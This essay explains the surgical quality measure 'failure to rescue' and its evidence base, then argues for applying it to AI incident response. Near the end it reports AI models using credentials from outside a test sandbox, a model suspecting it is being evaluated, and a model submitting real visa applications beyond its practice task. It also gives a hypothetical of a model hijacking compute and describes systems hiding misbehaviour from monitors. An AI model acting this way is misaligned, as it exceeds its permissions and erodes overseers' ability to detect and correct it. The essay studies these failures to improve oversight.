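# Failure to rescue: a measure from surgery applied to AI incident response

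## What failure to rescue measures

Failure to rescue is a measure of hospital quality: the share of patients with a complication of surgery who die. A complication is a harmful event during or after the operation, such as bleeding, infection or a heart attack. Tokareva and Romano (2025), in *Failure to Rescue*, trace the thinking behind the measure to accident research outside medicine and to anaesthesia in the late 1980s, where specialists argued that most accidents develop from small errors and can be interrupted at several points. On this view, hospitals cannot prevent every complication, but they should be able to spot one quickly and treat it. Despite the name, a "failure" is any death after a complication, including deaths that no hospital could have prevented.

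Jeffrey Silber and three colleagues introduced the measure in the journal *Medical Care* in 1992. They investigated whether the same factors predict death after surgery, complications, and death after a complication. Their sample was 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who had planned surgery to remove the gallbladder or to remove prostate tissue through the urethra. Death was associated with both patient and hospital characteristics, while complications were associated mainly with patient characteristics. Death after a complication was associated more with hospital characteristics and less with how ill the patient had been on admission.

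Failure to rescue still depends partly on the patient. Tokareva and Romano list old age, frailty, other illnesses and low socioeconomic status among the factors that raise a patient's risk of dying from a complication. A fair comparison of hospitals therefore still needs risk adjustment, a statistical correction for how ill the patients were beforehand. Two fairly routine operations are also a narrow base for a general claim about surgery.

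### Three rates and an identity

The 1992 study used three rates, which are easy to confuse:

- The death rate is deaths divided by all patients who had an operation.
- The complication rate is patients with at least one complication divided by all patients who had an operation.
- The failure-to-rescue rate is deaths among patients with a complication divided by all patients with a complication.

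If every death follows a complication, the three fit together exactly:

death rate = complication rate × failure-to-rescue rate

The number of patients with a complication sits on top of one fraction and at the bottom of the other, so it cancels.

A hypothetical hospital operates on 1,000 patients. Of these, 200 develop a complication, and 30 of those 200 die. Nobody else dies. The complication rate is 20%, the failure-to-rescue rate is 15%, and the death rate is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%. At a second hypothetical hospital, 100 of 1,000 surgical patients develop a complication and 30 of those 100 die, again with no other deaths. Its death rate is also 3%, but its complication rate is 10% and its failure-to-rescue rate is 30%.

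Silber's group posed this comparison in *Measure Evaluation 4.1*, a form they submitted in 2011 to the National Quality Forum, a US organisation that endorses measures of health-care quality. Which hospital is better depends on what causes the complications. If they come mostly from risks the patients already had, the first hospital is better, because it treated sicker people and lost no more of them. If they come from careless surgery, the first hospital is harming twice as many people and then treating the harm it caused. Silber's group take the first view, citing evidence that complication rates vary less with the hospital than death rates do, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

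### Ranking hospitals three ways

Part of that evidence comes from *Evaluation of the Complication Rate as a Measure of Quality of Care* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 1995), which ranked 57 hospitals by complication rate and by death rate, using data on 16,673 heart-bypass patients. After risk adjustment, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Many of the hospital features that usually go with good care were associated with higher complication rates, while mortality at those hospitals was as expected or lower.

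Silber's group repeated the analysis in 1997 with 74,647 general-surgery patients at 142 hospitals. Hospital rankings by death rate correlated at only 0.21 with rankings by complication rate, but at 0.90 with rankings by failure to rescue. The correlation between the complication and failure-to-rescue rankings was −0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A regulator who rewarded and punished these hospitals based on complications alone would have largely ignored their death rates. The group warned against using the complication rate by itself.

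The 0.90 also raises doubt about whether failure to rescue is needed, since it ranks hospitals in nearly the same order as the plain death rate. Silber's group gave several reasons for using it in their submission to the National Quality Forum. Everyone in the calculation already has a complication, so the patients are more alike than surgical patients in general, and errors in risk adjustment should matter less. The measure can also increase statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients and 200 complications, with 30 deaths at one and 46 at the other. A standard significance test on the death rates (3% against 4.6%) gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The same test on the failure-to-rescue rates (15% against 23%), which divide the same deaths by complications instead of patients, gives about 0.04.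 The gain is small, and it can disappear or reverse when complication rates differ between the hospitals.

Failure to rescue is probably useful mainly because it separates how often patients have complications from how often those patients die. This helps a hospital decide whether to spend money on preventing complications or on treating them, which an overall death rate can't do. Amir Ghaferi and colleagues later used the measure this way to compare hospitals with high and low mortality.

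### Which complications, and which deaths

The rate also depends on what counts as a complication, and studies disagree about that. *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* (Varrella, Benzoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 131 complications across 295 studies, with a median of ten per study. A long list that includes mild complications, which few patients die of, gives a lower rate than a short list of grave ones. *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) followed 41,506 patients in Switzerland with serious complications. About 5% of those with a blood clot in the veins or lungs died, compared with 29% of those with shock or cardiac arrest. Some studies count only deaths in hospital and so miss patients who die soon after going home, while others count all deaths within 30 days.

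The longest-running dispute is over whether to use Silber's definition or a narrower one that Needleman and Buerhaus designed as an indicator of nursing quality. They kept only six complications that they thought were sensitive to nursing: pneumonia, shock, gastrointestinal bleeding, cardiac arrest, sepsis and deep vein thrombosis. Their measure excludes deaths with none of these on record. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, created a similar measure that added kidney failure. Silber's list is far longer, and his definition excludes no deaths: a patient who dies with no recorded complication is counted in both the numerator and the denominator, as if there had been one.

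That rule ensures that the death rate always equals the complication rate times the failure-to-rescue rate. Suppose ten more patients die at the first invented hospital with no recorded complication. Under Silber's rule, the failure-to-rescue rate becomes 40 out of 210, or 19%. Multiplying that by the complication rate of 21% gives the correct new death rate of 4%. A definition that leaves out those ten patients still gives a failure-to-rescue rate of 15%.

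In 2007 Silber's group ran the three definitions on the same 403,679 Medicare patients.

| | Silber's original | Nursing version | AHRQ version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a listed complication | 46.8% | 10.8% | 9.7% |
| Deaths with a listed complication on record | 95% | 51% | 58.5% |
| Reliability | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Agreement with ranking by death rate | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Reliability here means how similar each hospital's rates are when the patients are split into two halves. Silber's version is the most reliable, but 0.32 is not high, and a single hospital's rate evidently contains a lot of noise. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because a measure that counts every death is bound to agree with the death rate better than one that leaves out over 40% of deaths.

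The nursing version is meant to judge nursing, and the AHRQ version is meant to pick out deaths that better care was especially likely to have prevented, so neither has an obvious reason to count other deaths. But the share of deaths left out varies widely between hospitals, which is harder to defend. Schwappach and colleagues used a later form of the AHRQ definition and found that it covered 55% of surgical deaths overall, but anywhere from 31% to 89% depending on the hospital. A comparison of two hospitals can therefore include about a third of the deaths at one and nearly all the deaths at the other.

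Silber's rule has its own limits outside planned surgery. Abe, Komori and colleagues (2020), in *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, studied 184,214 injured patients in Japan who had survived their first 48 hours in hospital. Of the 6,828 who died, 4,457 had no recorded complication. Multiplying the complication rate (12.7%) by the failure-to-rescue rate (10.2%) gives 1.3%, whereas the actual death rate was 3.7%. Poor records may explain some of the gap. But injuries also kill people directly, so treating all 4,457 deaths as failed rescues from unseen complications would be close to making up data. The identity between the death rate and the product of these two rates suits patients who arrive in reasonable health much better than patients who arrive already in danger.

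### Who writes the complication down

A complication enters the figures only if somebody notices it, records it in the chart and assigns it a billing code. Schwappach and colleagues report a check of 100 Swiss cases flagged by the codes, 82 of which were confirmed by medical records. Checking flagged cases can identify false alarms but cannot find complications that nobody coded.

Differences in how thoroughly hospitals look for complications are a worse problem. If the first invented hospital starts watching its patients more closely and records 400 complications instead of 200, with the same 30 deaths, its failure-to-rescue rate falls from 15% to 7.5% even though no more patients survive. An AI developer that searched harder for minor incidents would lower its own rate in the same way. Schwappach and colleagues cite a US study in which hospitals reporting better compliance with safety practices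 detected more complications and had lower failure-to-rescue rates. They take this as a sign that failure to rescue may reflect performance better than the complication rate does. They may be right, but some of the difference in failure-to-rescue rates could arise simply because those hospitals counted more complications.

Silber's group answered the general charge of bad data by pointing out that their figures come from claims that hospitals across the country file in a standard format and that Medicare checks before releasing. They conceded that claims can hide differences between patients that only the charts would reveal. But a standard format doesn't correct for some wards watching patients more closely than others. The group also entered "N/A" for controversy and contradictory evidence on the form they filled out.

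*Appeal of Measure #0351 for the Surgery 2015-2017 Project* (Burstin and Wilson, 2017) describes a dispute at the National Quality Forum over the AHRQ version of the measure. The forum's surgery committee doubted that claims capture complications reliably. Members also worried that a hospital could improve its score by transferring its sickest patients, which would hurt the score of the hospital that received them. The committee first declined to recommend the measure, then changed its mind after AHRQ sent more test data, though it still thought the measure was not specific enough to help hospitals improve. Tufts Medical Center appealed, arguing that the measure treated hospitals like it unfairly, and described four deaths to support its case.

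AHRQ replied that "treatable" had never meant that every death was preventable, and that risk adjustment exists for this reason. Its revised model accounted for the complication's severity and whether the patient already had it on arrival. One of the four Tufts patients had suffered a massive brain haemorrhage. The model estimated that patient's risk of death at 96%, so the death barely counted against the hospital. The estimates for the other three ranged from 41% to 61%, and AHRQ thought at least two of the four cases still deserved a second look. This reply deals reasonably well with transfers into a hospital, but it doesn't address the under-recording of complications.

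Medicare's measure has since moved somewhat closer to Silber's approach. Tokareva and Romano describe a new version that counts all deaths within 30 days of the first eligible operation and excludes patients whose only qualifying complication predates admission. Medicare has adopted it for the hospital reporting programme that affects payments in fiscal year 2027.

### Terms for AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or comes close to causing it. Hospital research offers a rough scheme for responding to one. Tokareva and Romano describe rescue as breaking down when staff fail to recognise a complication, relay what they know, or react in time. The matching stages for AI are detection, escalation and containment. Detection is noticing a sign of failure and recognising what it means, so seeing an odd log entry and dismissing it does not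 count. Escalation is passing the problem to people with the authority and means to act. Containment is stopping the failure from doing further harm, for example by shutting down the system or revoking its access. Rescue means completing all three stages before the harm becomes serious and irreversible.

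## Why death rates after surgery differ between hospitals

Silber's comparisons of hospitals by deaths, complications and failure to rescue relied on insurance claims, which critics distrusted. Amir Ghaferi, John Birkmeyer and Justin Dimick of the University of Michigan repeated the comparison with better records in a 2009 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their data came from the American College of Surgeons' quality programme, in which nurses record complications from patients' charts. In a 2019 talk at the University of Oxford, Ghaferi recalled that critics could no longer dismiss the finding as the result of unreliable data.

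The sample was 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007. It covered more than 150 hospitals and only operations with a death rate above 1%, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. The researchers ranked the hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate and split them into fifths. In the worst fifth 6.9% of patients died, compared with 3.5% in the best. Complications of any kind were a little less common in the worst hospitals than in the best (24.6% of patients against 26.9%), while major complications were a little more common (18.2% against 16.2%). The hospitals differed much more in how many patients died after a major complication, with 21.4% dying in the worst fifth and 12.5% in the best.

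### Splitting the gap

In the worst hospitals, 18.2% of patients had a major complication and 21.4% of those patients died, so about 3.9% of all patients died after a major complication. In the best hospitals, the rates were 16.2% and 12.5%, so about 2.0% of all patients died this way.

If the worst hospitals still had as many major complications as they do now but rescued patients as well as the best hospitals do, their 3.9% would fall to about 2.3%. If they instead matched the best hospitals on complications but rescued patients no better than they do now, it would fall only to about 3.5%.

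Both products are well below the actual death rates of 6.9% and 3.5%, partly because some patients die with only a minor complication on record, or none. In an English audit of emergency bowel surgery, *Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation* (2021), 172 of the 1,029 patients who died had no recorded complication. The rates also needn't multiply exactly to the overall death rate, because that rate is risk-adjusted and each figure is an average over many hospitals.

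Deaths that did not follow a recorded major complication add about 3.0 percentage points to mortality in the worst hospitals and 1.5 in the best. Taken at face value, deaths after major complications therefore account for only 1.9 points of the 3.4-point gap in mortality. The other 1.5 points could reflect complications that nobody recorded, minor complications that staff allowed to get worse, or sicker patients. The calculation shows that rescue matters far more than prevention in explaining the difference in deaths after major complications, but not that rescue explains the whole gap in mortality.

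Ranking the hospitals by mortality also somewhat favours rescue as the explanation, because deaths affect both a hospital's rank and its failure-to-rescue rate. A hospital that has an unlucky run of deaths among its sickest patients will tend to land in the worst fifth with a high failure-to-rescue rate, while its complication rate stays the same. Some of the difference between 21.4% and 12.5% is probably due to this kind of luck.

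### Sorting hospitals by volume instead

*Complications, Failure to Rescue, and Mortality With Major Inpatient Surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2009) found the same pattern among all Medicare patients who had one of six major operations on the heart, aorta, oesophagus or pancreas in 2005 and 2006. It again sorted hospitals by mortality, so the same doubt applies. Their 2011 study, *Hospital Volume and Failure to Rescue With High-risk Surgery*, is more convincing because it avoids this problem by sorting hospitals by how many operations they performed. It covered 37,865 Medicare patients who had part or all of the stomach, oesophagus or pancreas removed. Hospitals in the lowest fifth averaged fewer than two pancreatic operations a year, and those in the highest fifth averaged more than 27.

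The table repeats the calculation for each study. "Worse" and "better" mean the highest- and lowest-mortality hospitals in the first two rows, and the lowest- and highest-volume hospitals in the last two.

| | Complication rate, worse / better | Deaths after a complication, worse / better | Product, worse / better | Worse hospitals with better rescue | Worse hospitals with fewer complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
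| General and vascular surgery | 18.2% / 16.2% | 21.4% / 12.5% | 3.9% / 2.0% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Six major operations | 36.4% / 32.7% | 16.7% / 6.8% | 6.1% / 2.2% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Three cancer operations | 42.7% / 38.9% | 30.3% / 13.1% | 12.9% / 5.1% | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Pancreatic surgery alone | 38.3% / 27.7% | 26.0% / 9.9% | 10.0% / 2.7% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

Rescue has a larger effect than complications in every row. But in pancreatic surgery, matching the better hospitals' complication rate would by itself prevent over a quarter of these deaths.

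Although overall complication rates were similar, the types of complication differed between low-volume and high-volume hospitals. Across the three cancer operations, 16.7% of patients at the lowest-volume hospitals had lung failure and 10.6% had acute kidney failure, compared with 8.2% and 4.9% at the highest-volume hospitals. Ghaferi compares complications to dominoes, where an untreated infection can lead to organ failure and then death. The extra organ failures may have arisen that way, as a result of poor rescue, or they may have come directly from the operation, in which case the low-volume hospitals were worse at prevention than the overall rates suggest. Billing codes can't distinguish the two. But patients at low-volume hospitals were also more likely to die from the same complication. Pneumonia, for example, killed 37.4% of those who had it at the lowest-volume hospitals, compared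 with 13.7% at the highest-volume ones.

Wound infections were less common at the low-volume hospitals (6.7% against 8.9%) but more than three times as deadly. Those hospitals may have treated infections poorly, or they may have recorded only the severe ones.

Recent studies mostly agree that failure to rescue is less common at high-volume hospitals, with one large exception. *In-hospital mortality and failure to rescue following hepatobiliary surgery in Germany* (2020) reports similar complication rates at all volumes of liver and bile-duct surgery. After major operations, however, the risk-adjusted death rate among patients with a complication was 29.4% at the lowest-volume hospitals and 21.4% at the highest-volume ones. In *Association between surgical volumes and postoperative outcomes after gastric cancer resection* (2026), the failure-to-rescue rate was 7.3% overall and 3.0% in the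 highest-volume fifth. Of the 118 deaths in that study, 117 followed a major complication, so the overall death rate was almost exactly the major complication rate multiplied by the failure-to-rescue rate.

The exception is Switzerland, where Schwappach and colleagues unexpectedly found that the risk of death after a complication rose with a hospital's surgical volume. They suggest that big hospitals may take more complex cases than the data show, or may coordinate care less well. Their measure of volume also included all surgery, so a hospital could rank high while rarely performing a particular operation, such as removing a pancreas.

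Among 61 Swiss hospitals, the adjusted odds of death after a complication were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. A patient with an 18% risk of death at an average hospital would have a risk of roughly 11% at the best and 28% at the worst. Yet differences between hospitals accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in deaths, and patient differences and unmeasured factors accounted for the rest. Both results can be true because most hospitals are close to average and patients differ enormously. Schwappach and colleagues attribute 1,045 deaths over five years, about 15% of those in their sample, to worse-than-average hospitals. Two hospitals accounted for 39% of these excess deaths.

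### What the better hospitals have

Ghaferi's group later looked for hospital features linked to better rescue, using 1,945,802 Medicare patients who had one of six high-risk operations between 2007 and 2010. Failure-to-rescue rates differed by up to 11 times between the hospitals with the highest and lowest mortality. Rates were lower in teaching hospitals and in hospitals with advanced technology, more nurses per patient, or more than 20 intensive-care beds. Each of these features made a modest difference, with odds ratios from 1.02 to 1.62, where 1 means no difference. Hospital and patient characteristics together explained 12% of the variation between hospitals for operations to restore blood flow to the legs, and 57% for removal of the oesophagus.

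The group suspected that ward-level factors such as culture explain much of the rest. This was a guess about the remaining variation, which also includes chance and differences in illness that the data missed. Ghaferi's team looked for an effect of culture by surveying staff at 32 Michigan hospitals about teamwork and safety, but the answers were no better at hospitals with good rescue rates than at hospitals with poor ones.

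Specialist doctors in intensive care looked more promising, because Michigan hospitals that rescued patients well were more likely to have one, rather than the surgeon, directing treatment there. But when Ghaferi's team compared death rates before and after hospitals around the country hired a specialist, allowing for the general improvement in care over time, they saw no clear benefit. "There is no easy fix," he concluded in the Oxford talk. His explanation is that a new specialist achieves little if senior surgeons can overrule them. At his own hospital, the head of surgery had sided with the specialist in every dispute. That is one anecdote, but it would explain why hiring a specialist has a different effect from giving one authority.

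### Rescue on a ward

A complication often starts with small signs, such as a faster pulse, a slight fever, or the wrong kind of fluid in a drain. Somebody has to measure these and realise that they matter. *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* describes early warning scores, which prompt doctors to review a patient whose observations fall outside set limits. A nurse then has to reach a doctor who can act, and the doctor has to arrange a scan, antibiotics, a drain, another operation or an intensive-care bed before the patient gets much worse.

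Rescue can fail in ordinary ways. Ghaferi described nurses writing vital signs on scraps of paper and entering them later, and doctors carrying one-way pagers, so the sender never knows whether a message got through. Early mistakes also delay every later step. *Failure events in transition of care for surgical patients*, by Helling and colleagues, examined unplanned transfers to intensive care after surgery. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, one factor in delayed escalation was failure to see how ill the patient was.

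If the weak point is noticing complications, more nurses should help. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) linked survey data on the workloads of 10,184 nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals to the records of 232,342 surgical patients. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days and 7% higher odds of failure to rescue. These aren't really separate findings, because the study used Silber's rule that every death follows a complication, so both measures count the same 4,535 deaths. The study also compared hospitals at a single point in time, and those with few nurses may differ in ways that the adjustment for size, teaching status and technology didn't capture.

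A 2016 law in the Australian state of Queensland gives somewhat better evidence. It set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 outside the policy, before the change and two years after it. The odds of death fell by 11% where the law applied and rose by 7% elsewhere, though the rise could easily be chance. Having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, much as in Pennsylvania. However, hospitals were not assigned to the policy at random. The study also counted deaths among all medical and surgical patients, so extra nurses could have reduced deaths by preventing complications as well as by catching them. The wider evidence is less consistent. *The association between multi-disciplinary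 staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals* (2023), a systematic review, found that 7 of 12 studies linked more registered nurses to lower mortality, usually with small effects.

### Two trials with different results

The MERIT trial tested the middle of the process, calling for help. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports that the trial randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to set up a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as usual. Ward staff could call the team if a patient met criteria such as a pulse above 140 or more than 36 breaths a minute, or if they were seriously worried about the patient.

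Staff called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with teams and 3.1 times in those without. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive-care admissions was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care.

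*Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* lists several explanations the investigators considered. The teams may not have worked, hospitals may have introduced them badly or had too little time, or the trial may have been too small. Cardiac-arrest teams in the comparison hospitals were often already doing much the same job.

*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009), a later analysis of the same trial, offers weak support for the idea. It found that for every ten-point rise in the percentage of calls that were early, there were about two fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and about one fewer unexpected death per 10,000 admissions. But a call counted as "early" if it was not associated with a cardiac arrest or a death, so a hospital with fewer arrests will tend to have a higher share of early calls whether or not calling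 early helps anybody.

The Dutch PORSCH trial did much better. *Algorithm-based care versus usual care* (Smits, Henry and colleagues, 2022) studied patients who had part or all of the pancreas removed. The main danger after this operation is a leak of pancreatic fluid into the abdomen, which can cause sepsis, bleeding and organ failure. All 17 Dutch centres that perform the surgery began with usual care and switched to a new routine at randomly chosen times.

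Under the new routine, staff checked every patient daily from the third to the fourteenth day after surgery and entered vital signs, blood test results and drain output into a smartphone app. The app recommended a CT scan if, for example, the patient's temperature passed 38.5°C or a blood marker of inflammation passed a set level, even when the patient seemed well. It also gave advice on antibiotics and on when to insert or remove drains. The surgeon made the final decision.

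| | Usual care (885 patients) | Algorithm (863 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bleeding, organ failure or death | 14% | 8% |
| New organ failure | 10% | 5% |
| Deaths within 90 days | 44 (5%) | 23 (3%) |
| Deaths among patients with major complications | 44 of 290 (15%) | 23 of 301 (8%) |
| Recorded pancreatic leaks | 21% | 28% |
| Median day of first CT scan | 7 | 5 |

Major complications were about equally common in both groups, so the fall in deaths came entirely from a lower failure-to-rescue rate. Deaths among all patients also fell, so better detection didn't lower the rate merely by adding mild cases to the denominator. The rise in recorded leaks could be chance, but Smits and colleagues expected it because the standard definition counts a leak as significant once doctors drain it or give antibiotics.

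The size of the benefit is uncertain because the trial had only 67 deaths, and its confidence interval runs from an 8% to an 81% reduction in the risk of death. It is also unclear which part of the routine worked. A daily visit from a surgeon might have produced some of the benefit without any app. There is some evidence that the benefit lasts. *Long-term oncological outcomes following algorithm-based care versus usual care* (Schouten, Prinsze and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,090 of the patients who had cancer and found a 24% lower rate of death in the algorithm group after adjustment. Without the full adjustment, the difference was 15% and could have been due to chance.

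The results probably differ because patients in PORSCH were checked routinely, whether or not anyone was worried about them. In MERIT, a nurse had to notice the problem and call the emergency team, and a patient taking 36 breaths a minute is already in serious trouble. The Dutch centres completed the app's checks on 94% of the required days and carried out 75% of the CT scans it advised. Their staff also knew what they were looking for and how to treat it, whereas an Australian emergency team could be facing almost any illness. The main outcome affected 14% of Dutch patients under usual care but only about 0.6% of Australian admissions, so a real benefit was much easier to detect in the Dutch trial. No trial has varied these features separately, so how much each one matters is a guess.

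PORSCH also doesn't cleanly separate rescue from prevention. Draining a leak early rescues the patient from the leak and prevents organ failure, so how much of the benefit is credited to each depends on which event counts as the complication.

### Prevention still saves lives

Hospitals could have similar complication rates even if some complications are avoidable, because they might all be equally bad at preventing the same ones. In that case, a better method of prevention would save lives everywhere, even though comparing existing hospitals would never have revealed it.

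The surgical safety checklist may be an example. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item checklist, meant to improve teamwork and make care more consistent, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Major complications fell from 11.0% of the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 7.0% of the 3,955 studied after it, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. If every death followed a major complication, the death rate among patients with major complications fell only from about 14% to 11%, so most of the drop in deaths came from fewer complications.

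But this was a before-and-after comparison with no control hospitals, and MERIT shows why that is a problem. During that trial, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the hospitals with and without emergency teams combined. If every hospital had set up a team, people would probably have credited the teams with the fall.

The surgeon's technique matters too. In 2013 Birkmeyer and colleagues had surgeons rate videos of their peers performing weight-loss operations in Michigan. The lowest-rated surgeons had higher complication rates than the highest-rated. This is evidence against treating complications mainly as a sign of how ill the patients were.

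## The argument from hospitals to AI incidents

Atul Gawande, a surgeon and writer, carried the idea beyond medicine in "Failure to Rescue", a 2012 speech to graduating students at Williams College. He described an 87-year-old woman whose stomach twisted and became trapped in her chest days after an operation on an artery in her neck. The textbook death rate for this condition is 80%. A junior doctor felt that something was wrong with her belly, and her surgeon thought he was being alarmist but let him order a scan. The scan showed the twist, the team had her on an operating table within two hours, and she went home within a week.

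Gawande drew a general lesson from the Michigan research on hospital mortality. The best hospitals, he said, "didn't fail less. They rescued more." He suggested that human progress in general might work this way, and said rescue can fail through a wrong plan, an inadequate plan or no plan at all. His main example outside medicine was the 2010 BP oil disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed eleven men. The rig's crew noticed abnormal pressure in the drill pipe but took two hours to recognise how serious it was. They then sent the flow through equipment that couldn't handle the pressure, and for twelve minutes nobody sounded the alarm to abandon the rig.

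The slogan oversimplifies the data. Major complications were slightly more common at the worst hospitals, and differences in rescue did not explain the whole gap in deaths. BP is also an imperfect example. Gawande himself says that the pipe was badly designed and that the companies had ignored early signs of trouble, so better prevention might have saved the crew just as well as a faster response.

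### Related ideas about AI

Writers on AI have reached similar ideas from other fields. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) drew on studies of nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid, whose operators examine near misses and treat a long run without failures as a reason to look harder for problems. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) borrowed from cybersecurity to plan for AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. *AI incident response plans*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, comes closest to the hospital argument. It assumes that AI systems will fail but denies that catastrophe has to follow. In October 2026, US agencies published voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

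*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals review failures of clinical AI the way surgeons review deaths and complications, at regular meetings that look for causes without assigning blame. Reviewers would record what exposed the weakness, how the AI system or the people using it produced the risk, how care suffered, and what to change. One of the paper's five example cases concerns methotrexate, which can be dangerous if a patient takes a weekly dose every day. An AI tool accepted a label that mistakenly said "daily", and the proposed fixes include an automatic check on dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review.

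Two clinicians classified all five cases identically, but their agreement is weaker support because both co-wrote the proposal. Mui and colleagues also acknowledge that AI failures are harder to reconstruct than surgical ones. The vendor may have changed the model since the incident, and the instructions the model had at the time may be hidden or lost.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) suggest more broadly that the gravest AI safety failure may be the gradual loss of people's and institutions' ability to notice, dispute and correct errors, rather than a single catastrophic output. For example, a company might keep a human reviewer who approves everything because they lack the time and authority to do otherwise. The hospital equivalent would be a ward where nurses are still on duty but no longer take patients' temperatures. The paper is a perspective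 piece and does not estimate how common such losses are.

Nobody seems to have applied the term "failure to rescue" to AI incidents, so the argument here combines parts that these authors put forward separately. It has four premises:

1. Some AI failures will occur however careful developers are, at rates that developers can't much change.
2. Time passes between the first sign of a failure and irreversible harm.
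3. People can see the signs.
4. A response can stop the harm.

The conclusion is that developers and governments should move effort from preventing failures towards rescue.

### 1. Some failures will occur anyway

AHRQ says in its primer on failure to rescue that no amount of planning will prevent every complication. There are good reasons to expect the same of AI. O'Brien and colleagues point out that testing methods are immature and can't cover every use of a general-purpose model. Some dangers may appear only when a model interacts with other systems or hostile users, and a deceptive model might behave well until testing ends. Users can also extend a model's abilities after release by connecting it to new tools.

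But the premise's other claim, that developers can't do much about the rate, looks wrong. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports how Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, a twelvefold fall. Complication rates in the hospital studies varied far less.

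A defender of the premise can reply that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes the improvement as a finding from controlled tests. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

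This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the fall, but not to think that design makes no difference. So the premise holds only in the modest form that some failures will get through. That justifies having a plan for them, but not copying the reasoning from hospitals, where rescue became interesting because complication rates barely differed.

### 2. There is time to act

AI failures can develop far more quickly than surgical complications, which often develop over days. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

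How much time is enough depends on the speed of the response. Rescue succeeds if

time to detect + time to escalate + time to contain < time from first sign to irreversible harm

When there are only a few minutes to respond, any step that requires a meeting is too slow. O'Brien and colleagues therefore point to industries that have automated the first response. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, and nuclear power stations have systems that shut down the reactor.

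They also invent a case to show how this might work for AI. At one in the morning, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power, and about 15% of requests get irrelevant answers. An automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential customers once 3% of responses are unsatisfactory. Security staff work out the pattern by five. Their written plan authorizes them in advance to shut the model down completely, which avoids the delay of waking the chief executive for approval. However, the case is made easier by an obvious clue and a plan that happens to fit it.

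An automatic rule strict enough to catch fast failures will also stop systems that are working properly. Staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore them, and a shutdown may cut off customers who depend on the system for emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues suggest setting a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering a model's outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

Some AI failures leave plenty of time to respond. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anyone who had noticed the May applications could have prevented the August ones. The premise holds in cases like this, but in cases like Knight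 Capital it holds only if containment is automatic.

### 3. The signs are visible

Patients rarely hide their symptoms, and a thermometer works even if they try. AI developers can't assume that a system won't hide its misbehavior, or that their monitors will still work if it does. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) concludes that containing a problem requires being able to see it.

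A failure can also go unnoticed without any concealment. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, rather than immediately or eventually detectable. The true share could well be higher, since incidents that nobody ever noticed can't be documented.

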